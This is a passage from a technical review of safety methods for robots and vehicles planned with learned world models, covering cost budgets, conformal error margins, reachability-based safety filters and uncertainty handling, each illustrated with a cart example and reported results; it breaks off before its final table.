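*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) shows why a fixed budget on a learned cost is hard to choose. Its method, SPOWL, looks only three steps ahead. If a plan may contain one violation, an agent that replans at every step could collect about 70 violations in an episode of 200 steps. But with very small budgets, the agent explored too little and learned almost nothing.

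Adding a prediction of later costs to the three-step total does not solve this. Early in training, the predicted costs are high because the agent's behaviour is still unsafe, so few plans meet the budget. As the agent improves, the same budget becomes easier to meet.

SPOWL therefore adjusts the threshold. It trains a cautious policy with a Lagrange multiplier and averages the predicted reward and cost of several action sequences from that policy. The planner accepts only plans with at least the average reward and at most the average cost. If no plan qualifies, it uses the policy's own sequences. Before acting, the agent compares the predicted long-term reward and cost of the planned action with those of the policy's action, and takes the planned action only if it is at least as good on both. More than 60% of the agent's actions came from the planner.

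Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with SafeDreamer and with TD-MPC2, the world-model method that SPOWL builds on, which does not account for safety. The table lists reward and cost per episode after 5 million steps in five Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

| Task | SPOWL: reward, cost | SafeDreamer: reward, cost | TD-MPC2: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach a goal | 26.9, 1.5 | 12.0, 10.3 | 27.5, 52.3 |
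| Point robot, more hazards | 13.7, 4.8 | 5.2, 0 | 27.4, 179.0 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 10.0, 5.4 | 0.1, 0.3 | 33.4, 103.3 |
| Car, reach a goal | 31.3, 1.0 | 6.6, 0 | 34.8, 51.2 |
| Four-legged robot, reach a goal | 19.0, 0.3 | 1.1, 0 | 27.9, 72.6 |

SPOWL removed most of the cost while keeping much of the reward, although it lost more than two thirds of the reward in the button task. SafeDreamer had zero cost in three of these tasks, but it also achieved little. The comparison may understate SafeDreamer's performance, because Latyshev and colleagues gave all the methods sensor readings instead of images. Huang and colleagues had reported that SafeDreamer earned as much reward as DreamerV3 in the first task, with almost no cost.

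An average cost of 1.5 is low when the limit applies to the total, but it still violates a limit that must hold at every step. SPOWL's moving threshold also requires a plan to be only as safe as the cautious policy. If that policy were likely to overshoot by 0.7 m, a plan that overshot by 0.6 m could pass.

SPOWL does not reconstruct its inputs. Training on costs should help its latent state retain the information those costs depend on, but a limit added later might depend on information the latent state lacks. When Latyshev and colleagues added a reconstruction loss, safety did not improve and rewards fell. This differs from SafeDreamer's result, perhaps because sensor readings contain less detail for an encoder to lose.

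### Results from 2026

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the learned-cost approach to robots that follow natural-language instructions. Its world model predicts video, and a small network uses the current latent state and the next eight planned actions to estimate the chance of contact with an obstacle at each step. For each suite of four tasks, this network learned from 1,500 simulated trajectories, half of them with collisions. SafeDojo trains the robot's policy with imagined trajectories and a Lagrange multiplier, and the policy then acts without a planner.

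The main test was SafeLIBERO, in which a simulated arm must complete tasks without touching obstacles. When the obstacles were close to the target object, as in training, SafeDojo completed 53.25% of episodes without a collision. SafeVLA, which trains a policy under a safety constraint but has no world model, completed 45.00%. When the obstacles were further away but in the robot's path, the two were nearly equal, at 49.62% for SafeDojo and 49.50% for SafeVLA.

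Changing the multiplier during training had a small effect. In one task, safe success was 48% with an adjustable multiplier and 46% with a fixed one, while overall task success was 60% and 68%, respectively. The starting value mattered more. Safe success was 38% when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Training included only 20 to 100 updates, which left little time to correct a poor starting value.

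SafeDojo's cost is also a poor substitute for a limit at every step, because it averages the 16 highest contact probabilities in a path and compares the result with a budget of 0.2. A path with one certain collision and no other risk would score 1/16, or about 0.06, which is within the budget. The average predicted cost was 0.101 at the end of training, but the paper acknowledges that this does not show that the robot meets the original constraint in use.

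The strongest results for limits on physical quantities come from Kim, Yuceel and colleagues. They tested parking in three simulated settings, with 96 episodes in each. Their full method decodes positions and headings, adds a calibrated margin for prediction error, and replaces the rest of an unsafe plan with a stop. They compared it with a planner that uses a probe to predict the distance to the nearest obstacle and applies a large penalty when the prediction is negative.

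| Setting | Probe and penalty: successful, unsafe | Full method: successful, unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 29.2%, 36.5% | 84.4%, 0% |
| Tractor-trailer | 35.4%, 41.7% | 82.3%, 0% |
| Car in a realistic 3D scene | 57.3%, 12.5% | 99.0%, 0% |

Besides the penalty, the two methods differ in what they predict: one predicts a single distance and the other predicts the vehicle's movement. A closer comparison removed only the safety check from the full method. With the tractor-trailer, 34.4% of episodes were then unsafe and the success rate fell to 60.4%, so checking plans improved both safety and success. With no violations in 288 episodes, the true violation rate in similar situations could still be as high as about 1%.

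Kim, Yuceel and colleagues obtained these readable, adjustable limits by decoding an ordinary latent state, without separating its features.

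## Allowing for prediction error

A planner can reject every plan that its model predicts will pass 2.0 m and still send the cart to 2.1 m, because the prediction may be wrong. The usual remedy is a safety margin, but its size is hard to choose because errors grow along a rollout and the planner's search favours plans whose danger the model underestimates.

### How errors grow along a rollout

Suppose each step of a rollout adds an error of at most ε and multiplies any error inherited from earlier steps by at most L. After H steps, the error is at most

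ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹).

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proved a bound on multi-step prediction error that depends on the one-step error ε and the Lipschitz constant L. After ten steps with ε = 1 cm, the bound is just under 2 cm if L is 0.5, 10 cm if L is 1, and 1.13 m if L is 1.5. A perfect predictor still cannot correct an error in the starting state. If the encoder's estimate of the cart's speed is 0.1 m/s too low, the predicted position falls another 5 cm short at every step.

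Training can make the predictor more robust to its own errors by feeding its outputs back to it as inputs. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested this on simulated robot-arm tasks. Their planner looked five steps ahead and compared the predicted states with a target image. When trained on single steps, the model ranked an expert's actions reliably at distances of up to five steps. Training on five-step rollouts extended this to ten steps, but training on rollouts of up to twenty steps did not extend it further.

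Long rollouts can still be useful for ranking plans. When the planner looked thirty steps ahead, the model ranked the expert's actions above slightly altered versions. But enforcing a limit requires more accuracy. If the model predicts every plan's end point 20 cm short, it still ranks the plans correctly, but the cart can overrun the limit by 20 cm.

Shorter rollouts reduce prediction error but make distant goals harder to reach. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, and kept the rollout at five steps. The success rate fell from 92% to 41% when the target was twenty steps away instead of five.

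### Why a longer search can give a worse plan

Suppose 300 candidate plans would all really take the cart to 2.05 m, and the errors in their predicted peaks are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The model will predict peaks at or below 2.0 m for about 48 of these plans. If the planner rejects the rest, it keeps only plans whose peaks the model underestimates by at least 5 cm.

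Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured a similar effect in planners that try to reach a goal. In one task, where the agent must go through a door between two rooms, they ran the cross-entropy method on 148 problems and executed its current plan after every round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. This failure rate was at least 14% in seven of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner they tested.

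The model's own predictions barely helped identify plans that would fail. Tian and colleagues tried to tell failed plans from successful ones by their predicted cost, but this scored 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Measures of how unusual the predicted states looked scored at most 0.56 on this task, because the planner had found plans whose predicted futures looked realistic but were wrong.

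They traced the fault to the training data, where the recorded positions changed only half as much as the pictures showed. The model therefore predicted that actions would move the agent only half as far as they did, although its error on validation data looked normal. The same fault could make an agent with a position limit overshoot that limit by a large distance.

Their remedy, the round-trip check, uses a small network that takes two successive predicted states and estimates the total action between them. The planner penalises a plan if this estimate differs from the action in the plan. For example, a plan that lets the cart coast would be penalised if its predicted states show the cart slowing down. The check raised success from 39% to 76%, compared with 61% for a penalty on disagreement among five models. It gave no significant benefit where the planner already lost few solved problems.

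*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) instead retrains the world model on trajectories the planner produces, so that the training data cover the states that planning leads to. Both remedies reduce the errors a search can exploit, but neither establishes how large a margin the remaining errors require.

### A margin for the cart

Two of the four plans compared earlier for the cart stay within 2.0 m. The accelerations (−1, −1, −1) give a peak position of 1.95 m, and (−2, 0, 0) give 1.70 m. With a margin of 0.1 m, every predicted position must be at most 1.9 m, so the planner rejects the first plan and keeps the second. If the prediction is wrong by no more than 0.1 m, the cart goes no further than 1.80 m.

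The margin reduces progress by 25 cm here. A plan of (−1.2, −0.8, 0) would peak at exactly 1.90 m and lose only 5 cm, but the planner has to find it. The margin lowers the share of random plans that are acceptable from about 27% to 18%.

When the safety limit applies to a named feature, adding the margin only requires moving the threshold. Whether 0.1 m is enough depends on the model's errors, which need to be measured.

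### From held-out errors to a tube

Conformal calibration uses a model's measured errors to set a margin that covers its prediction error with a stated probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the split version, which measures those errors on data not used to train the model. The method works for any model, but an inaccurate model gets a wide margin.

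For the cart, a person could record 99 new runs and compare the predicted and real positions at each step. Errors are normally larger at step three than at step one, so the person first divides each error by a scale for its step, chosen from the training data. Each run's score is its largest scaled error. The table shows one run.

| Step | Scale | Error in this run | Error ÷ scale | Final margin |
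|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 cm | 1 cm | 0.4 | 2 cm |
| 2 | 5 cm | 3 cm | 0.6 | 4 cm |
| 3 | 12.5 cm | 5 cm | 0.4 | 10 cm |

This run's score is 0.6. To allow a 5% chance of error, the person sorts the scores of all n runs and takes number

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

where α is the permitted chance of error. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 0.8, the margin at each step is 0.8 times its scale, as in the last column. These margins form a tube around the predicted path. The plan that peaks at 1.95 m passes at step two, where its upper edge is 1.99 m, but fails at step three, where the edge is 2.05 m.

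Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give a short proof based on ranks. If the new run is of the same kind as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. By the same argument, the method needs at least 19 runs for a 5% chance of error and at least 999 for 0.1%.

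Using the worst error in each run makes the guarantee hold for all steps together. If each step had its own 95% margin and the errors were independent, all the margins in a 32-step plan would hold only 19% of the time. The score only needs to include the quantities that appear in the limit, so with a named or decoded position, a poor prediction of the lighting does not widen the margin.

The 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets and new runs. Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of the true coverage for a particular calibration set. It usually lies between about 90% and 98% with 99 calibration runs, and between about 94% and 96% with 1,000. Coverage can also vary between situations. The tube might hold in 99% of runs on an open track but 70% of runs near the limit, where coverage matters most.

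### When the planner undermines the calibration

The proof requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration runs and the new run are equally probable in any order. A new run on a wet track does not meet this requirement if all the calibration runs were on a dry one.

A planner can break exchangeability even if the track stays the same. In the example with 300 plans, a 10 cm margin is large enough for 97.7% of individual plans. A plan that actually peaks at 2.05 m passes only if the model underestimates its peak by at least 15 cm, which happens about once in 740 plans. But there is a 33% chance that at least one of the 300 passes.

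Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the general problem, which arises whenever someone selects cases by their predicted values. They solve it by computing the margin only from calibration cases that the same rule would have selected. For a planner, this suggests letting it plan from many starting states, executing the plans it chooses, and computing the margin from the prediction errors in those plans. However, the new margin changes which plans the planner chooses.

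*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related circular problem. A wider margin changes how a car drives, which changes how a nearby pedestrian walks and hence how wide the margin should be. The method starts with a margin known to be safe, collects data and updates the plan. Each update adds an allowance for how much the change in the car's actions could alter the pedestrian's path. If a change of 1 m/s² can move the pedestrian by at most 0.5 m, changing the acceleration by 0.2 m/s² adds 0.1 m to the margin. The safety guarantee still holds after the update, but it depends on a reliable bound on how much people react.

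### JEPA-Shield: a tube in physical units

In JEPA-Shield, published in November 2026, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues apply conformal calibration to their motion probe, the network that turns a frozen LeWorldModel's rollouts into a vehicle's future positions and headings. They use 1,000 held-out trajectories and allow a 5% chance of error. As with the cart, each trajectory's score is its largest scaled error across all steps and coordinates. The resulting tube covers 24 or 32 steps of 0.2 s, depending on the task, and the planner checks the worst vehicle placement within it. This matters particularly for the tractor-trailer, because uncertainty about the angle between its two parts can greatly enlarge the area the trailer might occupy.

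The safety check also requires a way to stop. It starts from a stopping sequence that has already passed, then tests the new plan's first step followed by a stop, then its first two steps and a stop, and so on. When a version fails, the check keeps the last one that passed. The planner then executes one step and plans again from a new image. The remaining steps and the stop become the next fallback. Stopping works well among parked cars, but other systems may need a learned set of recoverable states.

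The table adds two partial versions to the earlier comparison and shows the share of episodes that ended in successful parking. The scalar safety probe predicts only the distance to the nearest obstacle.

| Version | Car | Tractor-trailer | Car in a realistic 3D scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar safety probe and penalty | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |
| Motion probe, no safety check | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
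| Safety check, no error margin | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| Full method | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |

The full method had no violations. Removing its error margin caused unsafe episodes for the car and the tractor-trailer and lowered success.

Most of the difference in success between the scalar probe and the full method appeared before the safety check and the margin were added, so predicting the vehicle's movement in physical units seems to have helped a great deal by itself. For the tractor-trailer, the safety check then added 12.5 percentage points and the margin added another 9.4.

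No violations occurred in the 288 episodes, but at 95% confidence the true violation rate could be as high as about 1% overall, and about 3% for a single setting with 96 episodes.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. It applies to a plan that the vehicle carries out without replanning, but in the experiments the vehicle replanned every 0.2 s. One tractor-trailer run lasted 25.4 s, or about 127 plans, so allowing each plan a 5% chance of error would guarantee almost nothing about the whole run. The proof also covers only the end of each step, and a vehicle at its top speed of 1.5 m/s can travel 0.3 m between steps.

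The calibration does not cover errors in the map of unsafe areas. If the network that produces the map misses part of a parked car, even a perfect motion tube can pass through that part. The proof assumes that the planner's calculation of each limit never makes a position look safer than it is.

A further weakness is that the calibration trajectories used actions recorded from experts and other controllers, while the planner chooses its own. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues state that the guarantee applies to the chosen plan only if that plan is exchangeable with the calibration cases. The tests produced no violations, which suggests that the margins were wide enough in those tests but does not establish exchangeability.

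### Pixels to Proofs: margins in the latent state

In *Pixels to Proofs* (June 2026), Nath and colleagues plan without translating the latent state into positions. Each latent state combines the encoder's output with recent changes in that output, so it can represent speed. They calibrate the error in predicting the next latent state and use the result to size an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that should contain that error.

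*Planning with latent state constraints* divides the total permitted chance of error, δ, equally among the T steps of a plan, allowing δ/T at each step. With δ = 10% and ten steps, each step may have up to a 1% chance of error, so the chance of an error anywhere in the plan is at most 10%.

Their robust model predictive control chooses the planned actions together with a rule for correcting deviations, which corresponds to reducing L in the earlier formula. If each step adds at most 1 cm of error and the corrections halve the existing deviation, the deviation stays below 2 cm however long the plan is. The planner calculates a tube of latent states that allows for these errors and corrections, and requires every state in the tube to satisfy the limit.

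The failure classifier that defines the limit should give unsafe states negative scores. Nath and colleagues calibrate it on held-out unsafe images. If it wrongly scores some of these images as high as 0.3, for example, the planner may have to keep scores above 0.3. A further condition keeps the tube inside a region that contains about 90% of the calibration states. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy calibrate only the predicted chance of failure at which a backup policy takes over.

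Besides the limits on joint angle and gripper height, Nath and colleagues tested an obstacle that a rope had to clear. The table shows the share of runs without a violation.

| Planner | Joint angle | Gripper height | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 54.3% |
| Limit without a tube | 100% | 30.6% | 69.4% |
| Full method | 100% | 94.3% | 100% |

The tube made a large difference for the cube and the rope, where prediction errors often led to violations even when the predicted states were acceptable. It increased the planning time for one step of the cube task only from 0.35 s to 0.36 s. But each task had only 35 start and goal conditions, and observing no violations in 35 runs is compatible with a true violation rate of about 8%.

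The calibration also weakens the guarantee. For the rope, Nath and colleagues set the permitted chance of error at 40%, so even if that figure covers the whole plan, the guaranteed probability is only 60%. They also calibrated on data from the expert runs they used to train the models. A model's errors are usually smaller on its training data than on new data, so the margins may be too narrow.

### What each guarantee covers

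| | JEPA-Shield | Pixels to Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated prediction | Positions and headings over the whole plan | The next latent state, one step at a time |
| Units of the margin | Metres and degrees | Latent units |
| Permitted chance of error | 5% | 10% for the arm and cube, 40% for the rope |
| Errors in recognising danger | Not calibrated | Calibrated separately |
| Correction of deviations | Not included in the tube | Included in the tube |

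Pixels to Proofs calibrates its classifier separately, which partly fills a gap in JEPA-Shield. This calibration limits how often the classifier accepts unsafe images like those in the calibration set. But the planner searches for states that the classifier accepts, so it may find wrongly accepted states more often than this limit. The main theorem covers only whether the latent states stay in the tube, and does not combine this with the classifier's error rate into one probability of a real violation. The theorem also relies on a linear approximation of how deviations spread.

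Neither method can protect a quantity that the encoder has dropped. Because JEPA-Shield's tube is in physical units, a person can check it with a tape measure, which isn't possible for a margin in latent units.

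## Avoiding states from which a violation cannot be prevented

A planner that predicts perfectly can still break a limit if it doesn't look far enough ahead. Suppose the cart is at 1.2 m with a speed of 1.0 m/s, and its planner looks only one step ahead. Every acceleration takes the cart to 1.70 m, so every action passes the check and the planner may choose to accelerate. The cart is then at 1.70 m with a speed of 1.5 m/s, and whatever it does next, it will move to 2.45 m, which is past the limit. Actions that break no limit now can still lead to states where failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

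Looking two steps ahead would catch this mistake, but a faster cart requires looking further ahead. If the cart starts at 0 m and moves at 2.0 m/s, coasting takes it to 1.0 m and then to exactly 2.0 m, so a two-step planner accepts the plan. But once the cart reaches 1.0 m at that speed, it can't stop before 2.5 m. A person can calculate a cart's stopping distance and choose a long enough rollout. When a robot might knock over a stack of blocks, it is much harder to tell how many steps will pass between the mistake and the fall, and prediction errors grow with every extra step.

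### Recoverable states

A state is recoverable if some available behaviour avoids a violation from then on. Full braking lowers the cart's speed by 1 m/s per step, which determines how close to the limit it can safely be:

| Speed | Furthest recoverable position |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 2.0 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.5 m |
| 3.0 m/s | −1.0 m |

An agent can stay within this set by keeping a backup policy ready, like JEPA-Shield's stopping sequence. A safety filter then checks each action the planner proposes and replaces it if necessary. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs. Model predictive shielding accepts an action if the agent could take it, switch to the backup policy and reach a known safe state without breaking the limit. Another design, gatekeeper, also tests later switching times, as JEPA-Shield does, so it interrupts the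 planner less often.

Both designs are only as permissive as their backup policy. Suppose the cart's backup policy brakes gently, at 1 m/s². From 1.7 m and 0.6 m/s, it takes the cart to 2.0 m and then to 2.05 m, so the filter treats the starting state as unrecoverable. Harder braking would stop the cart at 2.0 m.

### Reachability in a latent space

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability looks for the safest possible behaviour instead of relying on one backup policy. It starts with a failure margin l(z), which is negative when state z violates the limit. For the cart, l(z) = 2.0 − p. The safety value V(z) is the smallest margin the agent will have from z onwards if it acts as safely as it can:

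V(z) = min{l(z), max over actions of V(next z)}.

Because of the minimum and maximum, V(z) is the value at the worst moment when the best actions are taken, so a state is recoverable if V(z) is at least 0. The table applies this test to the cart's first step, starting at 1.2 m and 1.0 m/s.

| Acceleration | Position and speed after one step | Margin l | Safety value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 m/s² | 1.70 m, 0 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
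| −0.8 m/s² | 1.70 m, 0.6 m/s | 0.30 m | 0 m |
| 0 m/s² | 1.70 m, 1.0 m/s | 0.30 m | −0.20 m |
| +1 m/s² | 1.70 m, 1.5 m/s | 0.30 m | −0.70 m |

The margin is the same in every row, so the one-step planner did not detect a problem. Only the safety value distinguishes the safe actions from the unsafe ones.

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) applied the method to latent states. They trained a world model on recorded images and actions, and they trained a failure classifier whose score serves as l(z).

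A computer can calculate V on a grid when the state is only position and speed, but one of their latent states had 544 numbers, which is too many for a grid. They therefore used reinforcement learning inside the world model to train a network that estimates V and, in the robot-arm experiments, a second network that serves as the safe policy, choosing actions with a high V. In their first experiment, each rollout began from a recorded observation and lasted 25 steps, which kept the predictions from drifting too far from the training data.

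The training target includes a discount factor:

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{l(z), max over actions of V(next z)}.

Without discounting, repeated updates need not converge to a single answer, so the original formula is a poor learning target, as *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains. But discounting can only raise V, which makes states look safer than they are. For the cart at 1.7 m and 1.0 m/s, V becomes 0.3 − 0.5γ, so any γ below 0.6 would make this unrecoverable state look recoverable. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) also objects that some discounted versions change the meaning of the safety value.

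The error shrinks as γ approaches 1. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) raised γ from 0.85 to 1 during training in one experiment. It also tested the learning rule on a system much like the cart, a particle with limited acceleration that must stay between two boundaries. A small network closely approximated the exact safety value.

Once trained, the filter predicts the next latent state for each proposed action. If V at that state is above a small threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the safe policy chooses the action for that step.

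### Experiments with a car, blocks and a bag of sweets

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy first tested the filter on a simulated car that moves at a constant speed and can only steer. The car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the filter received a picture and the car's heading. Because this system is simple, they could compare the learned safety value with an exact calculation. The filter reached an F1 of 0.984, against 0.987 for a filter trained on the car's true position and heading. It wrongly classed 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. The safe policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where doing so was possible.

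When the training data contained no right turns, the filter treated states as unrecoverable if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. This error made the filter too cautious, but missing data could also hide a danger.

The second task was to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The robot was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the violation at step 28, when they had fallen.

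The table shows the results of 50 runs per method. SQRL, an earlier method, estimates the risk of a violation and blocks actions whose risk is above a chosen level.

| Method | Lifted safely | Knocked over a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent reachability filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

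The filter reduced violations without making the robot stall, whereas SQRL was very sensitive to its threshold. However, one run in five still ended in a violation, and the difference of eight violations in 50 runs could be partly due to chance.

The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which sweets spilled. A policy that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in four, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. A better policy spilled one sweet in one run without the filter and one sweet in one run with it, so the filter did not seem to interfere with that policy.

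The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which were stiffer. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy suspect that the encoder captured the similarity between the bags but the predictor had not learned how the new ones moved. Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, has since applied the method to a walking humanoid robot, getting the best results by combining a camera with laser distance readings.

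### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

Switching to the safe policy can stop the agent from finishing its task. A control barrier function instead limits how quickly the safety value may fall:

V(next z) ≥ αV(z), with α between 0 and 1.

The filter then chooses the action closest to the planner's proposal among those that meet this condition. At 1.2 m and 1.0 m/s, the cart's safety value is 0.3. If the planner proposes coasting and α is 0.5, the next value must be at least 0.15, so the filter brakes at 1.4 m/s². The switching filter would brake fully, at 2 m/s².

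This requires a safety value that changes gradually. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that a failure classifier usually doesn't provide one. The classifier may give nearly the same score to every safe state, with an abrupt drop at the limit. The safety value then drops abruptly too, so it gives no warning until the agent is about to enter an unrecoverable state.

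They prove a bound on how steep V can be. If L measures how much the dynamics can stretch the distance between two states in one step, and γL is below 1, then V is at most

max{1, (1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γL)}

times as steep as l. With γ = 0.9 and L = 1.05, that is about 1.8 times. A gentler margin therefore guarantees a gentler safety value under these conditions.

LatentCBF adds a penalty that pushes the classifier's slope between safe and failed examples towards a chosen value. The penalty needs no extra labels. LatentCBF also trains the safety value on a mixture of actions from the safe policy and the task policy, because the filter must evaluate both.

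On a simulated car, the penalty cut the largest one-step change in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17. With the smoother margin, LatentCBF changed the car's actions by 45% less on average than a switching filter using the same margin. The reduction was 27% compared with the original switching filter, which made smaller changes.

The stronger evidence comes from the Skittles task, with 60 runs per method from three starting positions.

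| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function, smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented spills, but only LatentCBF helped the robot finish more often. With LatentCBF, the robot succeeded every time from a starting position where the unfiltered policy always spilled. It stalled only from another position, where the policy sometimes failed to grasp the bag safely. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues explain that the filter could push the robot into situations the task policy had not learned to handle.

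### Choosing a limit at run time

These filters learn one limit in advance, whereas *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a person specify the limit with an image of a situation to avoid. The failure margin falls as the current latent state becomes more similar to that image. Training uses randomly chosen images from the recorded data as possible limits, so the learned safety value takes the image as an input.

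The world model's latent states were a poor measure of similarity, so Agrawal and colleagues trained a projector, a small network that extracts the features relevant to the limit. In the car experiment, its training labels came from the true distance between the positions in two images. A threshold set by conformal calibration determines when the similarity is too high.

Across 50 different limits, the safe policy avoided the obstacle from 92.4% of recoverable starting states, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained on one fixed limit. Without the projector, the figure was 83.6%. With calibration for distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m plus a small margin, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m. On a real robot that swept sweets across a table, one AnySafe filter detected a forbidden region that lay between two others, while three filters trained on fixed regions all failed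 to detect it. The method handles only limits that resemble its training images, and training the projector still requires position measurements.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes filters that let people state the limit in words, such as "avoid the milk box". On a simulated grasping task, a filter that used camera images reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. The filter's training labels came from distances in the simulator. Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether 11 vision-language models could judge from images that a limit had been broken, and the most accurate model overall detected only 56% of the violations.

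### Unfamiliar states

A safety filter trained inside a world model can learn the model's mistakes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a car driving into a region absent from the training data. The model predicted that the car would suddenly reappear somewhere safe, so the region looked harmless.

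Their method, UNISafe, trains several predictors and measures how much they disagree about the result of an action. It adds this disagreement u to the latent state and changes the failure margin to

min{l(z), κ(ε − u)},

where ε is a calibrated threshold and κ sets the scale. A transition with u above ε counts as a failure, even if the predicted state looks safe. The safe policy therefore learns to avoid unfamiliar situations before reaching them.

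In a simulated task, a robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. Over 1,000 runs, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. The robot completed slightly more runs safely with UNISafe than with the original filter (72% against 68%). However, UNISafe overrode 38% of the robot's actions, compared with 7% for the original filter, and left 8% of runs unfinished, compared with 1%. UNISafe also reduced failures when Seo and colleagues replayed 50 failed attempts at the block-stacking game Jenga on a real robot.

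The calibration controls how often UNISafe misclassifies familiar transitions as unfamiliar. It does not guarantee correct predictions in familiar situations, and predictors trained on the same data can all make the same error.

### Wrong imagined futures

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, showed this weakness with a car that entered a slippery zone and moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictors still agreed, so UNISafe did not react and the car hit an obstacle. A filter from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) also failed. It adjusts its threshold when its estimates of the safety value are inconsistent, but estimates learned from the same wrong model can be consistent.

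Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state ẑ with the state z that the encoder produces from the next real image. The size of recent errors sets a radius around the next prediction, up to a calibrated maximum. The filter searches within this radius for the lowest V and uses it to decide whether to intervene. On the slippery patch, the errors grew and the filter steered away in time.

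They then ran 480 tests on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed successful and failed attempts under normal conditions, with a sudden forceful throw, and with delayed camera images. After forceful throws, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures, while the other two filters mostly did not. With delayed images, the new filter rescued twice as many failed attempts as the best of the three older filters.

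When Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model in a separate simulation, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the robot stuck. The new filter completed the most tasks, but it also left some unfinished because the task policy had not learned how to resume after an intervention.

The method reacts to errors only after they happen, which can be too late. Suppose the cart's brakes work at half strength on a wet track. From 1.2 m and 1.0 m/s, the filter accepts braking at 1.2 m/s² because it predicts a speed of 0.4 m/s at 1.7 m. The actual speed there is 0.7 m/s, so the cart will reach 2.05 m. When the filter detects the error, the cart is already in an unrecoverable state. Starting each run with the largest allowed radius, as Cao and Bansal do, reduces this danger but does not remove it.

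Their guarantee is also weak, because it limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often a violation occurs. With the settings used on the real robot and a run of 100 steps, the error could exceed the radius in up to 62% of steps, and this bound holds with only 75% probability.

### What a named feature would add

If the latent state had a feature p for the cart's position in metres, the failure margin could be 2.0 − p. This margin would be readable. It would also shrink gradually as the cart approached the limit, so it would not need LatentCBF's smoothness penalty.

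Changing the limit would not require retraining the safety value either. Subtracting a constant from l(z) everywhere subtracts the same constant from V(z), so lowering the limit from 2.0 m to 1.8 m means requiring V to be at least 0.2 instead of 0. Agrawal and colleagues prove a version of this result for a perfectly computed V and use it to adjust AnySafe's threshold. The result is of little use when l(z) comes from a saturated classifier, because the classifier's scores don't measure distance. A limit on a different quantity, such as speed, would still need a new safety value.

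Tabbara and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how much accurate physical quantities help. They trained filters that used the same distance-based margin but took either the true positions of objects or camera images as input. The table shows results for filters trained separately for each object, with 50 scenes per task. For wiping, success is the average share of dirt removed.

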